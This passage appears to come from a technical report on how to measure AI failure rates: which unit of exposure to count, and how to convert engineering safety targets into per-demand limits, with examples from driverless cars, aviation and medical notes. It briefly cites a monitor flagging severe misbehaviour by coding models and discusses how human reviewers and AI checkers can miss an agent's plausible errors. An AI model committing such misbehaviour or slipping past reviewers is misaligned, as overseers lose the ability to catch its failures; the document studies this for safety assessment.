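Leaving out unfinished tasks can bias the result. In an early run, three of the models Khanal and colleagues tested hit a daily request limit after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. In a real service, customers may give up because the agent is doing badly, so counting only completed tasks would leave out some of the worst cases.

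Tasks also vary in size, and some published "tasks" are only part of a task. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, each involving at least one use of a tool. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce only the final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol.

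This comparison of the two models is fair because both started from the same points. But Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 final turns, and a complete task with several turns would give the agent more chances to misbehave.

The simplest reproducible rule is to count every task that starts, however it ends. A developer would set limits on steps and idle time in advance, treat work by sub-agents as part of the original task, and report how many queries the tasks took.

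### Hours

An hour of service is different from an hour of running time, because availability figures count each hour of the day once, however many copies of a model are running. The Decoder reported 98.95% availability for Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, against an industry standard of 99.99%. Over a year, 98.95% would mean about 92 hours of downtime, and 99.99% would mean less than one.

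Wall-clock hours count every copy separately. About 830 copies of the customer-service agent run at a time, so a reader who sees only "per hour" could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of about 830.

Measuring use in hours also requires a rule for waiting time. The agent runs for six minutes per task, but customers might take another 18 minutes to type their replies. Including that time would lower the failure rate from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁵ per hour, even though the number of failures would be the same. It is sensible to count the time each copy spends generating text or waiting for a tool, but not the time it spends waiting for a person.

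Human-equivalent hours depend on a judgement of how long a person would take to do each task. Khanal and colleagues sorted their tasks by estimated human time and checked a sample of the estimates against their own completion times. Document tasks that took a person 45–60 minutes needed 4–8 tool calls, while software tasks that took a person just as long needed 15–25. An agent may therefore take several times as many steps in one human-equivalent hour as in another.

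A developer can make the unit reproducible by timing several skilled people on a sample of tasks and publishing the times before testing the agent. Changing these times afterwards would change the failure rate.

### Users

Figures per user are usually higher than figures per message for the same events. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A person who sends one worrying message among hundreds of ordinary ones adds a full user to the per-user figure but very little to the per-message figure. These figures describe what users wrote, not failures by ChatGPT, but the same arithmetic would apply to failures.

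The share of users and the share of messages affected by a problem are comparable only if both use the same definition of the problem. OpenAI reported signs of suicide risk in 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

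McBain and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 0.01% with a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, that 72% of teenagers have used AI chatbots as companions. They suggest different definitions may explain the gap. The units also differ, since OpenAI's figure is a share of messages and Common Sense Media's is a share of people.

A count of affected users also needs a time period. If 0.07% of users are affected each week, the yearly figure could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week.

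Some people also have many more chances of being harmed than others. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from about 130,000 users, an average of nearly eight each. A reproducible count would include every account that sent at least one query in a stated period, and would count an account with one or more failures as a single failure. A developer could also report the number of queries per account to show how much each person used the system.

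### Counting rules for each unit

| Unit | Counting rule | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | All generated tokens, including hidden reasoning; name the tokeniser | Measures the amount of text precisely | Differs between models; longer answers lower the rate |
| Query | Every completed call to the model under test, including retries and sub-agents | Easy to take from server logs | Software can multiply calls without helping anyone |
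| Conversation | One thread, closed after 24 hours without a message | Includes failures that build up over several messages | Lengths vary widely; memory links separate conversations |
| Agent task | Every task started, with limits on steps and idle time set in advance | Close to the job a customer wants done | Tasks differ in size and in chances to fail |
| Wall-clock hour | Active time summed over all copies, without waits for people | Matches the unit of many engineering targets | Faster systems do more work in each hour |
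| Human-equivalent hour | Human working times measured on a sample and fixed before the test | Compares systems of different speeds by the work they do | Depends on whom the developer timed |
| User | Accounts with at least one query in a stated period, each failing at most once | Shows how many people a failure reaches | Hides repeated harm and differences in use |

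## Choosing the unit that follows the harm

A company that follows these rules can count any of the seven units consistently, but it still has to choose one. The best unit is the one whose count rises and falls with the harm people suffer. To find it, the company describes how the harm happens, identifies the moments when a failure can cause it, and counts them.

Road-safety research offers a model. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, defines exposure as any event, limited in time and space, that could become an accident and that demands road users' attention. Examples are braking, overtaking, and passing an oncoming car with no barrier in between. These events last a few seconds, so researchers can count them and calculate risk as the share that end in an accident. Elvik calls a kilometre of driving a "black box" because it doesn't show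 what happened along the way. Tokens and hours of an agent's running time have the same weakness.

### The doubling test

A candidate unit is right only if doubling the number of units, while everything else stays the same, would roughly double the expected harm.

The test is useful only when one unit changes and everything else, including the other units, stays the same. If the customer-service agent's workload doubles, its tasks, queries, tokens, hours and serious failures all double, and every unit seems to pass. Suppose all the agent's serious failures are wrong refunds. If it writes twice as many tokens but issues the same refunds, customers suffer no extra harm, so tokens fail the test. If it issues twice as many refunds with the same number of tokens, about twice as many will be wrong, so refunds pass.

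A developer can try this on real records by comparing groups of tasks that differ in one unit and are otherwise alike. Such groups are hard to find because longer tasks are often harder too. *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk* (Janke, 1991) describes the same problem in driving. Someone who drives half as many miles as another person would be expected to have considerably more than half as many accidents, because people who drive little do much of it on congested city streets, while people who drive a lot do most of it on freeways. The mile seems to fail the test, but the two drivers also differ in the type of road they use.

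Even with a good unit, harm may not exactly double when exposure doubles. *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (2013) describes cases where twice the traffic comes with less than twice the accidents. Elvik expects risk to fall as events become more common, because road users learn from repetition. An AI model that stays the same between updates does not learn this way, but the people supervising it might get better at catching its mistakes, or might stop checking. The test should therefore require only a rough doubling.

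### False statements

A false statement does harm when somebody relies on it, so the claim is usually the right unit to count. An answer with twice as many claims of the same kind will contain about twice as many false ones, but using more words to make the same claims doesn't add any. Sometimes, though, one false claim is enough to make the whole document fail. If a court throws out a filing because it cites an invented case, a second invented case makes little difference, so the filing is the better unit.

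AI-written medical notes show how much this choice matters. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments, mostly on different instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4, with 25 transcripts of medical consultations in each. Two doctors checked every sentence of the resulting 450 notes for statements without support in the transcript ("hallucinations"), and every sentence of the transcripts for relevant information that the note left out. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Dividing the totals by 450 gives the rates per note:

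| Error | Rate per sentence | Average per note | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 3.8 | 0.64 |

In an average note, omissions outnumber hallucinations nine to one, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. The ratios differ because the omission rate is a percentage of transcript sentences, which average 110 per transcript, while the hallucination rate is a percentage of note sentences, which average 29 per note.

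Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. That is true of a single error, but a patient is exposed to the whole note, and the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

Notes averaged 0.42 hallucinations, but fewer than 42% of notes contained at least one, because some contained several. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the errors clustered. The 25 notes from one experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

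Differences in units may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure, from Asgari and colleagues, is a rate per sentence and could be twenty times higher as a share of notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses to African primary-care clinicians (3.4%). This may well be a better result than 1.47% of sentences, because it is a share of whole responses. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* measures both the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of notes that contain any such claim, which avoids the problem.

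### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent does irreversible harm when it carries out an action, such as sending a payment or publishing a private file, so the unit should be the irreversible action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether people can undo an action depends on the tool and how difficult the action is to reverse in practice, not on who approved it. A developer can therefore list the irreversible actions before a test and count every one the agent takes, including those a person approved.

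*Can You Undo It?* (2026) offers a definition for such a list with its irreversible class, which covers disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, and other consequences that nobody can recall or compensate for. The study replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, containing 12,076 proposed tool calls, to find which actions would have triggered a pause. Developers could similarly count risky actions in existing logs.

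They should test their undo functions before relying on them. In one of the study's scenarios, the agent changed a document and somebody then edited a separate paragraph. One way of undoing the agent's change also erased the later edit in all four trials, while another removed only what the agent had written.

Counting by action also makes the failure rate more stable. If refunds become a larger part of the customer-service agent's work, its failure rate per task rises, but its rate per refund stays the same. The agent also can't lower its rate per refund by doing more harmless work, the kind of averaging that the FAA forbids for failures confined to one phase of flight. This assumes ordinary use, because an attacker can provoke the riskiest action repeatedly.

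Counting actions still ignores differences in their size. A command that deletes 10,000 customer records counts the same as one that deletes a single record. The developer could report separate rates for small and large deletions, or count records instead of actions.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm builds up gradually. A chatbot might agree a little more strongly with a user's delusion in each reply, until the user acts on it. Doubling the length of every conversation could then more than double the harm, so the message fails the test as a unit, and the conversation passes only if conversations stay the same length.

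A developer could deal with this by reporting separate rates for conversations of, say, up to 20 messages, 21 to 100, and more than 100. Within each band, twice as many conversations should mean about twice as much harm.

If the harm carries over from one conversation to the next, the better unit is one user over a fixed period, such as a month. In OpenAI's tests of its May 2026 safety updates, safe responses for suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations, and by 39% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. A test on single messages would have missed both improvements and the failures that prompted them.

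### Distress counted by user and by message

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 give the same kinds of distress in two units:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

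For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The two are linked by how much people write:

worrying messages per affected user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × average messages per user

If the average user sent 50 messages a week, an affected user would send about seven that showed signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is very rough because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would give between three and twelve messages. The formula doesn't work for suicide risk because the two columns define it differently. The rows also overlap, so adding them would double-count.

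Someone planning support services would want the share of users, because it indicates how many people may need help. An engineer would want the share of messages, because ChatGPT has to respond well to each worrying message.

None of these is a failure rate for ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. It chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the other 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, and multiplying it by 0.01% would be meaningless. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses to such conversations in real traffic had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after.

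The estimates are also uncertain because these messages are so rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and a detector catches every one but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages. About half of the messages it flags will be false positives. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Its May 2026 update reported better test results but gave no new estimates of the share of users or messages affected.

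### Loss of service

An outage harms the people who need the service while it is down. The number of outages is a poor measure of this harm because a two-hour outage counts the same as a two-minute one. Minutes of downtime are better, but they pass the doubling test only if demand is steady.

The customer-service agent handles an average of 8,300 tasks an hour. A one-hour outage blocks about that many at a typical time and about 2,100 at night, when traffic is a quarter as high. Either outage reduces that day's availability to 95.8%. A better failure rate is the number of blocked tasks divided by the number that customers wanted to start. Customers may give up or try repeatedly during an outage, so the company would have to estimate the number of wanted tasks from the same hour in previous weeks. It should also count urgent tasks separately, because a customer can wait an hour for a refund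 but not to report a gas leak.

### Why researchers count crashes per mile

Among AI systems, driverless cars come closest to having a settled unit of exposure, which is miles driven. A car meets junctions, pedestrians and other vehicles as it moves, so doubling its miles on the same roads at the same hours should roughly double its opportunities to crash. Governments also estimate how many miles people drive, which helps researchers compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers.

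Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of people driving on surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
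| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the result. It examined about 50 million earlier driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

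If the denominator is vehicle miles, the numerator has to count vehicles too. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so it compares itself with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the 1.9 figure instead would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

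The mile is the accepted unit for crash rates, but companies must report only their driverless cars' crashes, not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method can include every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show which cars crash more often.

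### What changes per hour or per trip

Changing the unit can alter a comparison substantially. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, divided the same US driver deaths by trips, hours and miles. The table shows the risk for drivers aged 70 and over as a multiple of the risk at ages 60–69:

| Unit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 1.30 | 1.54 |
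| Hour | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Mile | 1.73 | 2.08 |

The older men made almost as many trips a year as the younger group (813 compared with 826), but their trips averaged 7.7 miles instead of 10.2. They therefore look more dangerous per mile than per trip.

Rolison and Moutari prefer an index that multiplies the number of trips by the average minutes per mile. It reduces the multiples to 1.09 for men and 1.22 for women. But the index fails the doubling test, because if a driver doubled the length of every trip at the same speed, it would stay the same even though the driver would have more chances to crash. The low multiples are therefore better read as a sign that slow city driving explains part of the gap than as a corrected measure of risk.

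The same thing could happen with driverless taxis. Suppose a taxi drives two empty miles for every five with a passenger, while people driving themselves have no empty miles. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would become 75% per passenger trip. If the taxi instead took 20% longer than a person over the same route, with no empty miles, the reduction would be 85% per hour, although nobody would be safer. The mile is the right unit for judging how well the car drives, but the trip is better for someone deciding how to get home.

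### Adjusting for roads and hours

Miles pass the doubling test only if the extra miles are like the old ones. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers in 50 US urban areas had 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A fleet could lower its overall crash rate just by driving a larger share of its miles on freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways for now. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives separate human rates for freeways, ranging from 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

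Surface streets also differ within a city. Waymo adjusts for this with a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, which weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

adjusted human rate = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If a driverless fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the human rate adjusted to that mix is five. If the fleet has four crashes per million miles, it would look worse than people before the adjustment and better after it.

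The results for 271.3 million miles do not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is. People do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are two to six times the average, and Waymo's fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight. In a separate study of 127 million miles that matched driving by place, day and hour, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had, including 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

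*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites such studies to argue that a denominator alone does not make a comparison valid. The same applies to AI agents. If one company's agent handles $10 refunds and another's handles disputed $5,000 refunds, their failure rates per refund are no more comparable than crash rates from a freeway and a city centre.

### When to state two units

A rate per risky action measures how well the system performs, but people also care how often they are exposed. Their overall risk can rise even as that rate falls. For example, if an agent halves its failure rate per refund but each customer requests four times as many refunds, their yearly risk doubles.

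A company should therefore state both rates when use varies widely between people or is growing quickly. If one in 5,000 refunds involves a serious failure, a customer who requests two refunds a year has a yearly risk of about one in 2,500. A small shop that processes 500 refunds a year through the same agent has a 9.5% chance of at least one serious failure, if failures are independent. An average per user would misrepresent the risk for both.

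The public may need a third figure, the total. In March 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that comes to almost three injury crashes a week, and the total will rise as the fleet grows even if the cars drive just as well.

### One common unit or several

The argument for a common unit is that people can compare failure rates only if they measure exposure in the same way. *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management*, a review of road-injury research, found the results of different studies hard to compare, partly because researchers measured exposure differently. It considered travel time the most versatile measure. A common unit also makes it harder for a company to pick the denominator that makes its product look best.

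The argument for harm-specific units is that a common unit, such as the task, can be irrelevant to the harm. An agent that only reads documents and one that transfers money could both fail once in 50,000 tasks, but the consequences would be very different. Harm-specific units are also easier to use for AI than for road traffic. In 2014, Elvik could only hope that future cars would count events such as lane changes, whereas an agent's software can already log every payment and deletion.

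A harm-specific unit is better for deciding whether a system is safe enough, because that decision depends on the harm. For example, a bank that lets an agent transfer money should set its maximum acceptable failure rate per transfer. Someone comparing agents that do different jobs needs a broader unit, such as the task. If each developer also publishes how many risky actions its agent takes per task, readers can convert one rate into the other.

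## Converting an engineering target into an AI failure rate

A bank that wants to limit failures per transfer will rarely find a target in that unit, because engineers state most of their targets per hour. To convert an hourly target, the bank has to work out how much of the allowed failure rate the AI may account for and how often the AI has a chance to fail. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that when a language model is only one component of a system, its developers have to justify its reliability requirement against the whole system's requirements, safeguards and dependencies between parts.

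The conversion has five steps:

1. Start from the target for the whole system, such as 10⁻⁷ severe failures per hour.
2. Allocate a share of it to the AI component.
3. Estimate how many demands per hour the component will face.
4. Divide the share by the number of demands per hour. The result is the highest acceptable probability of failure per demand.
5. Relax that probability to allow for later safeguards, such as human review, but only where evidence shows that they don't fail together with the component.

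### Finding the component's share

The target depends on what the rest of the system does when the component fails. Two research designs for aircraft use neural networks for similar work, interpreting camera images of an airport, but the failure limit for one is a million times stricter than for the other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a network that looks for no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that helps to steer the aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Losing that steering could be catastrophic, and the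 FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Dong and colleagues describe a method for deriving a requirement for one component from a hazard. They demonstrate it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. They begin with what the mission must achieve, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from the equipment. They then examine each flow of data inside the vehicle with a list of guide words, including "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", and ask what could cause each fault and what would follow. For example, the object detector might misclassify an object and send a wrong value to the path planner. The vehicle could then navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment or hit it.

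Next, Dong and colleagues write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. They try different probabilities for the failures at the bottom of the tree until the hazard at the top is rare enough. The misclassification probability they settle on becomes the detector's requirement, and it covers only the misclassifications that matter for safety. If the detector can't meet the requirement, the developers retrain it or improve another part of the vehicle.

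The arithmetic of a fault tree depends on how the failures combine. If any one of several failures can cause the hazard, their probabilities roughly add up, so the limit has to be divided among them. Suppose a payment service has a limit of 10⁻⁷ wrong payments per hour, and a payment can go wrong because of the AI agent, the customer database or the banking software. If the designers reserve 10⁻⁸ each for the database and the banking software, that leaves 8×10⁻⁸ for the agent. If the hazard requires two failures to coincide, their probabilities multiply only when the failures are independent.

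### Dividing by the number of demands

Once the component has its share, the rest is a division:

p = L ÷ D

The highest acceptable probability of failure per demand is p = L/D, where L is the component's limit in dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose this formula for machine learning. They took it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery, and write it as a minimum probability of success, P > 1 − L/D. They reason that a learned component resembles a sensor because its output also varies with its surroundings.

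Their example is a component that estimates the distance to an object. For SIL 3, the specification requires the estimate to be within a safe range with a probability above 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸. The hourly limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷, so a failure probability of 2.5×10⁻⁸ per demand corresponds to four demands an hour. If a vehicle relied on a new estimate ten times a second, and any bad estimate could cause an accident, there would be 36,000 demands an hour and the acceptable failure probability would be 2.8×10⁻¹² per demand, 9,000 times stricter. A developer who copied the SIL 3 figure without checking the demand rate would miss this difference.

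Even the figure for four demands an hour is very hard to support with data. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the safe range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the average. A component that must be accurate to within a metre would need a standard deviation of no more than 18 centimetres. But few tests would include errors that far from the average, and glare on a camera lens might cause large errors much more often than a normal distribution predicts. Morikawa and Matsubara consider the method attractive because it needs no extra hardware, but they acknowledge that engineers have little experience with it.

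Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software reaches its SIL through rigorous development, so achieving the right value of p does not by itself give a component SIL 3.

The formula also treats all demands as equally risky, although the chance of failure can change during a task. A developer who underestimates D by a factor of ten will accept ten times too many failures, so if the demand rate is uncertain, it is safer to use the highest plausible value.

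### An aircraft sign detector

Pai's sign detector shows how a strict limit for a system can turn into a surprisingly loose one for a neural network. Pai adapted the example from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and kept the first three limits in this table, but worked out the limit per image afresh:

| What the limit covers | Limit | Where it comes from |
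|---|---|---|
| Failure of the warning | 10⁻³ per flight hour | Limit for a minor failure |
| Signs missed by the detector | 4×10⁻⁴ per flight | Share allocated to the detector |
| A sign missed while taxiing | 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | Two signs per flight on average |
| A sign missed in one image | 0.1 per image | At least 6 detections in 12 images |

The average flight lasts four hours, so a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour is 4×10⁻³ per flight. The detector's share is a tenth of that, or 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. Dividing by two signs per flight gives 2×10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai calls this a limit "per taxi operation", which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

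The last step depends on how many images the camera can take before it is too late to stop. The system has to detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The camera takes 12 images in that time, about ten per second.

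The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If m is the chance of failing on one image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For m = 0.1, the chance of exactly 7 failures is 4.7×10⁻⁵ and the chance of exactly 8 is 3.2×10⁻⁶. The chances of more than 8 failures add very little, so the total is 5.0×10⁻⁵. A network that fails on one image in ten would therefore miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. Pai calculates that the system would reach the limit at m = 0.124 and chooses 0.1 to leave a margin.

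By the same calculation, the network could fail on about 17% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but on only about 8% if the system needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for the system to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves these false alarms for future work and admits that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The choice of formula also affects which failure rate is acceptable. According to Pai, the original case study used a Poisson distribution, a rougher approximation, and accepted a failure rate of 0.19 per image with five detections. The binomial sum gives that detector a 4.0×10⁻⁴ chance of missing a sign, twice the limit.

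### When all twelve images fail together

The binomial sum assumes that each image is an independent chance to see the sign. Pai acknowledges that this is false, because a camera that takes ten images a second photographs nearly the same scene repeatedly, as with the stop sign in fog.

In the worst case, the network detects the sign in either all 12 images or none. A network that fails on 10% of images would then miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit of 2×10⁻⁴.

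A much smaller overlap would also break the limit. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, while the failures on all other signs are independent. The failure rate per image barely changes, but the chance of missing a sign rises to at least 10⁻³, five times the limit. The limit therefore requires that fewer than one sign in 5,000 be undetectable for the whole approach.

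Pai replies that engineers should use the binomial model only to set the requirements, not to verify them. They have to test the finished detector on realistic image sequences against every requirement, including the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The reply works if engineers test that limit directly. Pai also argues that the requirement of 0.1 per image meets the safety target "by construction". This is harder to accept because the construction assumes independence. A detector could pass the test on single images and still miss far too many signs. The figure of 0.1 is a useful target for the people training the network, but only a test on whole approaches to signs can show that the system is safe enough.

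An AI developer who runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority answer relies on the same assumption. If the model fails on 10% of prompts because it misunderstands them, it will probably misunderstand them again on the next attempt.

### Giving credit for safeguards

Many AI systems have safeguards that check the model's output before it can do harm. A developer who relies on them can accept more failures from the model itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper on AI safety methods, considers safeguards that each fail with a probability of 0.1. Three of them would all fail one time in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they all had the same weakness.

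AI systems that check one another often have the same weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. Taking the majority result of five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. If each program failed 10% of the time, the majority of five independent programs would be wrong 0.9% of the time. With half that improvement, the majority would be wrong about 5.4% of the time.

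The same paper cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. Adding a second model to check the first is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has tested how well it catches the first model's mistakes.

Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independence either. The runway system in the report by Paul and colleagues has three cameras, each connected to its own neural network. At night, the average error of the network they studied was more than four times as large as in any daytime condition. If all three units used that network, darkness would make them all less accurate at the same time.

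Kläs and colleagues offer a better way to calculate the credit. Their stop-sign detector is allowed to miss a sign without giving a warning with a probability of at most 0.002. Suppose the detector misses 200 signs in testing, and a second program that checks for uncertainty flags 85 of them. That is 42.5%, but the share may be high by chance in this sample. Kläs and colleagues therefore credit the program with catching only 30%, the lowest share consistent with the result at 99.99% confidence.

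The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require assuming that the detector and the second program are independent. It measures the second program on the detector's failures, so any weakness they share lowers the program's score.

Kläs and colleagues also make deductions. They assume that the car is outside the conditions covered by the tests 0.05% of the time, for example because it has crossed a border, and that the detector always fails there. A GPS check wins back part of this deduction. They then deduct another 0.1% because people may have labelled some of the test images wrongly. The acceptable failure rate in testing changes with each step:

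| Adjustment | Highest acceptable failure rate in testing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| Deduct use outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 |
| Credit the program that flags uncertain results | 0.0021 |
| Credit the GPS check | 0.0025 |
| Deduct labelling errors | 0.0015 |

They give no numerical credit to more advanced programs that try to recognise unfamiliar images. Such programs may well help, but nobody can measure how many unfamiliar images they would catch, because that would require a representative sample of all such images, which is impossible to collect.

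The same approach works for human review. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of planted errors but only 60% of the errors an AI agent actually makes, because the agent's errors look plausible. At a 99% catch rate, the agent could fail 100 times as often as it could without a reviewer, but at 60% it could fail only 2.5 times as often. The company should use the 60% figure, and lower it if the sample was small.

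Morikawa and Matsubara explain that if a separate monitor can stop the system whenever the AI component does something dangerous, engineers can treat the component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor then has to meet the safety integrity level that the component would have needed. Engineers also have to rule out causes that could disable both the monitor and the component, and faults that could spread from one to the other.

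### A language-model agent

The customer-service agent in the running example makes 12 queries in six minutes, or 120 per hour of running time. Suppose the company adopts the limit of 10⁻⁷ severe failures per hour that British regulators set for all of an airliner's systems together, and allocates all of it to the agent. The company then has to decide which queries count as demands.

| Queries that count as demands | Demands per hour | Highest acceptable probability of failure | One failure in every |
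|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 8.3×10⁻¹⁰ per query | 1.2 billion queries |
| One in 1,000 | 0.12 | 8.3×10⁻⁷ per demand | 1.2 million demands |

The second row would be right if only one query in 1,000 could do severe harm, for example by issuing a large refund. Both rows allow one failure in ten million hours, even though the second row's limit is a thousand times higher.

The agent's record is 2×10⁻⁴ serious failures per hour, or 1.7×10⁻⁶ per query. If all the failures occur in the one query in 1,000 that can do severe harm, the rate is 1.7×10⁻³ per demand. In each unit, the agent's failure rate is 2,000 times the limit. Comparing its rate per query (1.7×10⁻⁶) with the limit per demand (8.3×10⁻⁷) would make it seem to be within a factor of two of the target.

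The serious drawback of counting only the risky queries is that the company might overlook some. A query that seems only to read a file could also reveal private information. The company could guard against this by assigning half the limit to the known risky queries and half to everything else. The limits would then be about 4.2×10⁻⁷ per risky query and 4.2×10⁻¹⁰ per other query. The second limit is too strict to test in practice, but it shows how certain the company has to be that the other queries are harmless.

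### Wall-clock hours or hours of human work

Per-hour targets were written for machines that work at a roughly fixed speed. An AI agent may finish in seconds what takes a person all morning, so the company also has to decide which hours to count.

Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds over a task that would take a person an hour. In wall-clock time, the task lasts 1/120 of an hour, and a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour becomes 8.3×10⁻¹⁰ per task. In human-equivalent time, the task lasts a full hour and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per task:

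| Hours counted | Length of the task | Limit per task | One failure among 1,000 copies running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock | 1/120 hour | 8.3×10⁻¹⁰ | Every 14 months |
| Human-equivalent | 1 hour | 10⁻⁷ | Every 3.5 days |

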